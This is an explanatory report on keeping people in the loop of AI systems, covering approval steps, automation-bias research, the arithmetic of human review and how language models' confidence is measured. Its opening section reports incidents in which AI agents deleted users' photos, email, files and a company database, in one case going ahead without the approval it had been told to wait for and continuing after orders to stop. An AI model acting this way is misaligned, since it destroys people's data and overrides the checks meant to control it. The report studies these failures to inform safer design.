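# Human-in-the-loop design for AI systems: showing uncertainty, requiring approval and red-teaming

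## What does it mean to keep a person in the loop?

Human-in-the-loop design means deciding where people can notice and stop an AI system's mistakes. In the strict sense, a human is in the loop when the system's output takes effect only after a person has decided on it. The reviewer is whoever accepts, corrects or rejects that output, such as a doctor, caseworker or programmer. Some systems only give advice, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and leave people to act on it. Others, known as AI agents, take actions themselves, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments.

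In a typical case of advice, hospital software marks one area of a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, as suspicious. A radiologist then studies the image, agrees or disagrees with the mark, and signs a report. Nothing happens to the patient because of the mark alone, and if the mark is wrong, the radiologist has the image as grounds for overruling it.

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov set Claude Cowork, a desktop agent from Anthropic, to tidy his wife's computer. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. A script from the agent then ran a delete command on a folder the agent had treated as empty. According to the agent's own message, which Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quoted from a screenshot,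 the folder was the existing "photos" directory. Davidov said it held 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* put the loss at more than 15,000 photos, which bypassed the Trash because the command ran in the terminal (the window for typed commands). Davidov recovered them from an earlier iCloud backup. The story rests on his own account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* words it as an allegation.

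Like the radiologist, Davidov had to make a decision before anything happened, but he had no equivalent of the image. He approved a description of some files, and the agent then deleted different ones. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, which covers the same agent, lists a permission request among the built-in safeguards but still advises people to keep sensitive files out of any folder the agent can reach.

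### Before, during or after

A person can approve an action before the system takes it, watch the system work and interrupt it, or review what it did afterwards. Only approval meets the strict definition of keeping a person in the loop, because in the other two cases the system acts first.

A person can believe they are in the first position and find they are in the second. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), told the open-source agent OpenClaw to look through an inbox, suggest what to delete, and do nothing until she approved. It started deleting anyway. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes how two typed orders to stop failed and Yue ran to the machine to kill the processes by hand. The likely explanation, which commenters offered at the time, is that the large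 inbox filled the agent's context window (the limited amount of text it can work from at once), and the software then compressed the older text, including her instruction. If that is right, her approval requirement existed only as text in the chat, and nothing outside the model enforced it.

Interrupting also works only if the person acts before the damage is done. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot was having Claude test a safeguard against accidental deletion when the test's cleanup step began deleting his home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, he stopped the process too late to save 700 GB of data, though he later pieced most of it together from other records.

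Reviewing an AI's action afterwards takes the time pressure off the reviewer, but its value depends on whether anyone can undo the action. TechRadar's *I broke something* (September 2026) relays a developer's account of an agent that was clearing out a test folder, followed links from it into his live files, and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. The agent reported the mistake promptly and plainly, but this helped less than it might have because the cleanup had also destroyed the file history he could have used to restore them. When an AI gives advice instead of acting, as when it reads medical scans, the equivalent is an audit of past readings, which may come too late for the patient but can still improve the next reading.

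Some systems, by contrast, have nobody in any of the three positions. At PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, an agent trying to fix a credentials problem sent its cloud provider one command that deleted a storage volume holding the company's database and backups. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* notes that the provider's system had no confirmation step for that command.

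### Right or wrong, accepted or rejected

Each output that reaches a reviewer ends up in one of four cells.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | A right output takes effect | Under-reliance: the reviewer discards a right output |
| AI is wrong | Over-reliance: a wrong output takes effect | The reviewer stops a wrong output |

The terms are standard in research on how people use AI advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) survey 22 experiments and describe the goal, "appropriate reliance", as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They also note that the simple table leaves out what the person would have decided alone. A doctor who accepts a correct diagnosis may have checked it, or may already have held the same opinion. To tell these cases apart, 20 of the 22 experiments had participants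 decide, see the AI's advice, then decide again. About half of the 22 also measured reliance from the cases where the first decision and the advice disagreed.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. In the table, it moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. This reduces under-reliance in the top row and does harm only in the bottom row. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but over-reliance can also occur without it, as when a radiologist examines the image carefully and still misses the software's mistake.

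A person and an AI system show synergy when they do better together than either does alone. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital tool that diagnoses correctly in 90% of cases, used by doctors who are correct in 80% on their own. If the doctors reach 87% with the tool, they have improved, but the tool alone would still have been correct more often. Synergy would require more than 90%, and according to In-Mind's reading of the research, synergy is rare.

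### The arithmetic of review

Whether review lowers the number of errors comes down to three quantities. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils by changing them to wrong ones. Two kinds of error remain after review. The AI's uncorrected errors make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the newly spoiled answers make up (1 − e)f. So:

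error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

When there are only two possible answers, 1 − c is the rate of over-reliance and f is the rate of under-reliance. With more than two, a reviewer can reject a wrong answer without correcting it, by replacing it with another wrong one.

In this example, a reviewer checks 1,000 cases from each of three AI systems, corrects half of the AI's errors (c = 50%) and makes one in twenty of its right answers wrong (f = 5%).

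| AI's error rate | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors after review | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 | 14% |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 | 5.9% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row. Review removes 60 errors per thousand with the weakest system and only 5 with the middle one, and it nearly triples the error count with the strongest. This is because when a system is almost always right, the reviewer has few errors to correct but many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one.

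Review reduces errors only when the corrections outnumber the spoiled answers, that is, when ec > (1 − e)f, or equivalently e > f/(c + f). For this reviewer the threshold is 0.05/0.55, or about 9.1%. If the AI's error rate is lower than that, the AI makes fewer mistakes alone. In-Mind's doctors use a tool that gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so to reduce errors they must correct its wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil its right ones. If they spoil 5% of the right answers, they must correct more than 45% of the wrong ones.

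Strong systems can still be worth reviewing, because the formula counts every error as equally bad, and often they are not. Suppose the 2% system is an agent, and "spoiling" a right output means refusing a harmless command, which causes a minute's delay. The reviewer stops 10 harmful actions per thousand and blocks 49 harmless ones. Review then prevents more harm than it causes if a harmful action is more than 4.9 times as bad as a needless refusal, and losing a folder of family photographs is far worse than that. (This leaves out the time spent reviewing all thousand actions.) The case for review is harder to make for a diagnosis, because a right answer turned into a wrong one can hurt the patient as much as the AI's own error.

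A second, probably more serious simplification is that the example holds c and f fixed while e changes. This assumes that a reviewer checks a nearly perfect system as attentively as a poor one. Research on automation gave reasons to doubt this decades before today's AI systems existed.

### What the early automation research found

Much of the vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a technical report on the remote control of undersea vehicles. Its ten levels of automation became widely known through the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the person does everything without help, and at level 2 the computer offers a full set of options. The three positions described above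 are levels 5 to 7. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it, and at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person. At level 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that a person's abilities change as the computer takes over more of the work, although a scale of this kind can suggest otherwise. Writing mainly about process plants, she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, usually monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. She cited vigilance studies showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers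 without noticing what they are. The skills needed for taking over also fade with disuse, so the operator is out of practice when the machine fails.

Bainbridge's sharpest point is that if a computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, the person has no sound basis for checking its decisions one by one. She called the monitor's task impossible. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems*, also from 1983, described the same jobs as combining very high responsibility with "very little to do". In the formula, this is an argument that c falls as e falls. A reviewer who sees an error once a month catches a smaller share of errors than one who sees an error every hour.

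The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues then measured how an automated aid affects its user's attention. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A commission error is following the aid's wrong directive without checking it against other information, or even though other information contradicts it. In the experiment, 80 students flew a simple flight simulation and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid did not announce six events, and for six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted.

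Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives (about 65%), even though the correct reading was on the same screen. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain these errors, since the students guessed on average that it was right about 82% of the time, and it was actually right 94% of the time.

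So c depends on more than a person's skill. The unaided students' results show that almost anyone could spot the six events, but having the aid made people miss two in five of them. A designer therefore cannot estimate how many errors reviewers will catch by testing them without the aid. Even so, the aid helped on the many events where it was right, by enough to outweigh the harm on the few where it was wrong. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it.

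Pilots have also made errors in simulations, although students with nothing at stake may be careless in ways that professionals are not. Aviation Today (2000), reporting on this research, described simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka's explanations include a preference for easier thinking, making less effort when others share a task, and deference to the computer as an authority.

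### Three ways to change the result

The three design choices affect the formula in different ways. Showing the system's uncertainty along with its answer is meant to raise c and lower f by directing the reviewer's effort to the outputs most likely to be wrong. This works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Requiring approval before high-stakes actions is meant to raise c above zero where an uncaught error would do the most harm, although frequent requests can make the reviewer less attentive and lower c again (approval fatigue). Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the tool fail so that its developers can fix what they find, is meant to lower e before the tool is released.

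## Does a human reviewer reduce an AI system's errors?

A human reviewer reduces an AI system's errors mainly when the reviewer is more accurate than the system. When the system is more accurate, a person who can overrule it usually adds more errors than they remove. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, which pools results from earlier experiments. They searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes (an effect size is one measured difference, and an experiment with several conditions has several). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are directly relevant to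 human review.

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, size of error or quality of the work, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to a common scale, Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the average performance of the person and AI together minus the average performance of a baseline, divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread around their average), with a correction for small samples. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean that the pair scored 2.3 points below the baseline.

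| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the person is better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI is better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

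On average, people did better with AI than they did alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation. But there was no synergy on average, because the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, like the doctors in In-Mind's example. The average for augmentation is less certain than the one for synergy, because statistical tests showed signs of publication bias, meaning that studies in which people improved may have been more likely to be published. The tests showed no such signs for synergy.

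The synergy figures varied widely. About 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any one system.

### Who is better alone

The strongest predictor of the result was whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. The pair did better than either alone when the person was more accurate, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate, so removing the person from those experiments would have improved the results.

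One set of experiments in the collection shows both outcomes, with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. Participants classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Participants judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right only 55% of the time alone, close to chance, and 69% with the AI. Compared with the AI alone, human review removed 17 errors per hundred cases in the bird task and added four in the hotel task. In the review formula, e was 27% in both tasks, so the difference must lie in c and f.

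Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at judging when to overrule it. For example, someone who knows birds can see that the AI has confused two species, but someone who can't recognize a fake review can't tell which of the AI's verdicts to doubt. This explanation is plausible and is similar to Bainbridge's argument about monitoring a machine that makes better decisions than its operator, but it is still a hypothesis.

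The kind of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better of the two members working alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, pairs did somewhat better, but with only 34 effect sizes the gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit a division of labor, because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. Most review is closer to a decision task, as when a radiologist accepts or rejects a mark on a mammogram or a programmer allows or refuses a command.

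In most of the decision experiments, the AI produced a complete answer and the person then decided what to do with it. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, giving the person and the AI the parts each did better. They averaged a g of 0.22, but the interval of −0.42 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

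### Whether participants had a fair chance

Participants in these experiments rarely found out whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 studies and argue that this makes the results look worse than they need to be. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no outcome feedback (being told the correct answer after each case). Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback in any condition. Without it, reviewers have little chance to learn where the AI tends to go wrong or how their own judgment compares with the AI's.

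The effect of explanations seemed to depend on feedback. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, synergy was negative (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn over many cases how reliable the AI is.

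This idea is promising, but the evidence for it is thin. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the comparison is correlational, and studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways that helped the pair. The positive estimate also rests on only 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues checked the factors from the original meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the result held, but they checked only the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. Three studies with data on individual cases provide better evidence. Their participants gradually learned to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were, as long as they had informative signals to learn from.

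Even if feedback helps, many real reviewers get it late or not at all. A radiologist may not learn for months whether a shadow was cancer, and a caseworker who refuses an application may never learn what would have happened if they had approved it. The experiments without feedback may be more realistic for jobs like these.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline raise a more basic objection in their 2025 conference paper *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful*. As Berger and colleagues summarize it, even an ideally rational participant could not identify the correct response in many experiments on AI advice, including some in the meta-analysis. For example, participants might see an AI's verdict on whether a hotel review is fake without knowing how often the AI is right or what share of the reviews are fake. They cannot work out how much weight to give the verdict, so it is unfair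 to call them biased if they follow one that is wrong.

The objection weakens claims about why people fail, but the pairs judging hotel reviews still did worse than the AI alone, whether the fault lay with the participants or with what the researchers told them. An employer who gives reviewers equally little information would probably get a similar result.

Human-AI pairs also seem to waste useful information. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers collect human and AI judgments separately and combine them with a statistical rule. The two judgments often complement each other, but people struggle to combine them in their heads.

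### Experts with a more accurate assistant

Participants in the meta-analysis ranged from online workers and students to doctors, and the type of participant made no significant difference. Experiments with professionals show in more detail what goes wrong.

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. An AI algorithm from 2019, trained on more than 250,000 X-rays, gave a probability for each of several conditions. Radiologists read some cases from the image alone and others with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave their own probability for each condition and recommended whether to treat or follow up. Since no definitive test exists for most of these conditions, the researchers took the combined judgment of five experienced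 chest radiologists as the right answer.

The AI was more accurate than almost two-thirds of the participating radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though their estimates moved clearly towards the AI's. Confident predictions, with a probability near zero or one, made their diagnoses better, and uncertain ones made them worse. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their diagnoses. The radiologists could therefore add useful information, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

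Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with what correct probabilistic reasoning would produce and found two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own information, which is the opposite of automation bias. Second, they treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspicious, the same shadow may well have raised the AI's probability, so the AI's agreement adds less than a separate test would. In the researchers' model, the harm comes from counting the same evidence twice, while giving the AI too little weight cannot make anyone's estimates worse on its own, since even underused information helps a little.

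Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI. They kept that conclusion when they revised the paper in November 2025. They leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had wrong beliefs about how accurate the AI was. The difference matters in light of Hullman's objection, because telling people how accurate a system is should be easier than changing how they reason.

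People may underuse AI advice for different reasons in different settings. In an interview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes a fact-checking experiment in which participants underused the advice mainly because they overrated the accuracy of their own information. Any tendency to underrate the AI explained less of the problem.

Language models have produced a similar gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in late 2023 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, either with GPT-4 and conventional resources or with conventional resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than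 the physicians who did not have it, but the physicians who did have it gained little of that advantage.

More recent reviews of medical AI have not contradicted the earlier findings. Medical Economics (August 2026) cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

How much a physician gains from AI advice seems to depend on what they already know. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. The gains shrank markedly when the models' answers were biased. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most of the randomized evidence comes from written cases. Doctors may use advice differently while they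 are still talking to the patient.

### Experts shown a wrong answer

When an experiment relies on a system's own mistakes, its results depend on both how often the system is wrong and how often people notice. Researchers can separate the two by planting errors themselves.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with each of its five answers marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always three points off, because the work had either four correct answers and deserved an 8, or one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. No AI system took part, so the experiment isolates the effect of the label.

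The researchers measured how far each teacher's final grade was from the fair one. This is an average distance and does not show what share of teachers caught the error. Comparing it with the original three points gives a rough idea of how much of the error the teachers removed:

| Proposed grade | Supposed source | Average distance from the fair grade | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
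| Too harsh | Colleague | 1.38 points | 54% |
| Too harsh | AI | 1.58 points | 47% |
| Too lenient | Colleague | 1.93 points | 36% |
| Too lenient | AI | 1.81 points | 40% |

Teachers corrected harsh grades less when the grades were labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label left the final grade 0.30 points further from the fair one, a gap 22% larger than with the colleague label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics. Without those adjustments, the difference was 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference.

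Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* presents the result as a flaw in how people oversee AI. The table suggests a broader problem, because most of the uncorrected error also appeared when the grade was labelled as a colleague's. Teachers stayed close to the first grade they saw, even though the same screen had everything they needed to work out the right one.

It is less clear why the AI label mattered. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that teachers saw a strict AI as competent. But the same teachers rated AI graders as less able than human ones, and they gave those ratings after choosing a grade. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant. The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology,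 though the differences between these groups and the others are uncertain. The survey took about seven minutes and involved a single exercise and no real student, so teachers may have taken less care than they would at work.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong.

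Training in the weaknesses of AI does not seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group with error-free recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

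The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT. Part of the 14-point difference may reflect the lost benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The mammogram figures have the same limitation, since they compare wrong suggestions with right ones.

A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same basic design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about how accurate the recommendations were scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (interval 1.4 to 13.9). So the way a system presents its advice can change the performance of trained reviewers, even when the errors are the same.

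### What a more accurate system would change

The results on synergy depend on how accurate the AI is, and most of the systems studied are old. Those in the meta-analysis date from mid-2023 at the latest, the radiology algorithm from 2019, and the GPT-4 trial from late 2023. As systems improve, they overtake reviewers on more tasks, and review starts to hurt on tasks where it used to help. The reviewer and system together may still make fewer errors than they used to, because the reviewer is accepting better advice, but they would make more than the system alone.

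The planted-error experiments measure human behavior, so a better AI system would not directly change their results. The teachers responded to a label, the mammogram suggestions were simulated, and researchers inserted the errors that the physicians saw. The ChatGPT-5.1 trial therefore does not show how often that model makes mistakes on its own. The average result of the radiologists' experiment does depend on the 2019 algorithm, but radiologists could still count the same evidence twice with a better one.

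People might catch errors at a different rate in practice. The physicians saw planted errors in half of their cases and the radiologists in 12 of 40, so both groups had many chances to become suspicious. When a system is rarely wrong, reviewers may pay less attention, as Bainbridge described, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. But professionals may check more carefully when a mistake could harm a patient or student, which was not the case in any of these experiments.

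## How does an AI system estimate its own uncertainty, and how accurate is the estimate?

An AI system's confidence can help a reviewer find its likely errors only if right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. This property is called discrimination. It differs from calibration, which requires, for example, that 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are correct.

Suppose a system reads 1,000 scans and gets 800 right. If it assigns 80% confidence to every reading, it is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer with time to check only 200 scans has no basis for choosing which ones. A random selection would include about 40 of the 200 errors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use constant confidence of this kind to show that calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability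 to separate correct answers from wrong ones.

Suppose the system gives 99% to every right reading and 95% to every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, since the readings at 95% are never right, but a reviewer who checks the 200 least confident readings finds every error. Discrimination therefore matters more for choosing what to check, while calibration matters when someone has to act on the number itself, such as deciding whether a 5% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy.

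Poor calibration is also easier to repair. Anyone with a record of past readings could check how often this system's "95%" readings were right and relabel them to match. Relabelling can't help the system that always gives 80%, because all its answers have the same score.

### Scoring confidence

The Brier score measures how far each confidence was from the outcome. If p is the confidence in an answer, and y is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, then:

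Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Zero is perfect. Here are five answers from an imaginary system:

| Answer | Confidence | Result | (p − y)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 4 | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 5 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |

The last column adds up to 1.35, so the Brier score is 1.35/5 = 0.27. The one confident mistake contributes more than half of that score. A system gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually believes, so overstating or understating its confidence doesn't help.

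Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

In the 90% bin, two of three answers were right, a gap of 23.3 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In the 60% bin, one of two was right, a gap of 10 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 3/5 × 0.233 + 2/5 × 0.10 = 0.18. The result depends partly on how many bins the researcher chooses.

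Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The five answers above score 0.58.

If the imaginary system had always reported 60% confidence, which is its actual accuracy, its ECE would drop to zero and its Brier score would improve to 0.24. But its AUROC would fall to 0.5, meaning it would lose what little ability it had to flag its own errors.

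### Where the number comes from

Most systems that sort things into categories compute a score for each possible answer, then rescale the scores to look like probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that this rescaling does not ensure that the scores match how often the system is right.

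Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and compute a probability for every token that could come next. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the confidence. For a longer answer, a confidence score has to combine many token probabilities. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) uses their geometric mean as one of its scores. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, this is the cube root of their product (0.405), or about 0.74. This score measures how predictable the wording was, so a true statement in unusual words can score lower than a familiar falsehood.

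Token probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues note in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that a model may write "therefore the answer should be: C" before giving its final answer. The letter C is then highly probable, however weak the reasoning was. Many commercial providers also withhold token probabilities, and those that are available can be unreliable. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) reports on a small language model that predicted people's "likes" with 53.6% accuracy. The Brier score of its token probabilities was 0.294, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving 50% every time.

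Another approach is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure agreement. If seven of ten runs produce the same answer, the confidence is 70%. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten runs take about ten times as much computation as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 100%. With free text, a person or program must also judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing.

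The easiest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer. This works with any model, but the number is generated text, so it can reflect the wording of the prompt or the habits of human writers. In one test by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5, as people's estimates often are, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. Even so, for the three models that allowed a comparison, the stated numbers were often slightly better calibrated than the token probabilities.

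Training may raise the confidence scores that models give. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who rate a model's answers during training may reward answers that sound confident. Wang and colleagues found that three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers a confidence below 50%, and that wrong answers clustered at the same high values as right ones.

Developers can train a model to estimate its confidence more accurately. Wang and colleagues had one model answer each training question 50 times, then set a target confidence for each answer halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solved a question 60% of the time, the target was 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. On general-reasoning questions unlike those in training, this cut the ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.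 Both measures improved on the original model, to 0.18 and 0.71, only after further training that rewarded both correct answers and good Brier scores. A developer who reports only a lower calibration error may therefore have made the confidence estimates less useful for finding mistakes.

### How accurate language models' stated confidence is

Language models are usually overconfident, and more so on hard questions. In a preregistered study by Michael and colleagues, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 gave an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty without changing the kind of question, the researchers had the models guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they had already reached. The models also estimated the probability that each guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these estimates with the actual probabilities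 from US life tables.

For the one-year margin, the models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 34.2% when the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, they were underconfident, with an average confidence of 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, probably because confidence responds to difficulty but not strongly enough. This pattern is awkward for human review because reviewers most need a warning on hard cases, where the models are overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, against 0.150 for the others.

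In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues published *Confidence Bench*, a test of stated confidence on 200 private four-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models (three of them the same GPT-5 model at different levels of reasoning effort) answered everything three times. In this selection of the results, the last column is the Brier score each would have got by always giving its own overall accuracy as its confidence:

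| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.169 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

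The two best models scored far better than they would have by giving the same confidence for every answer, so their confidence estimates helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored better if it had given 55% every time. It was among Google's newer models when ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested it, so a newer model is not necessarily well calibrated.

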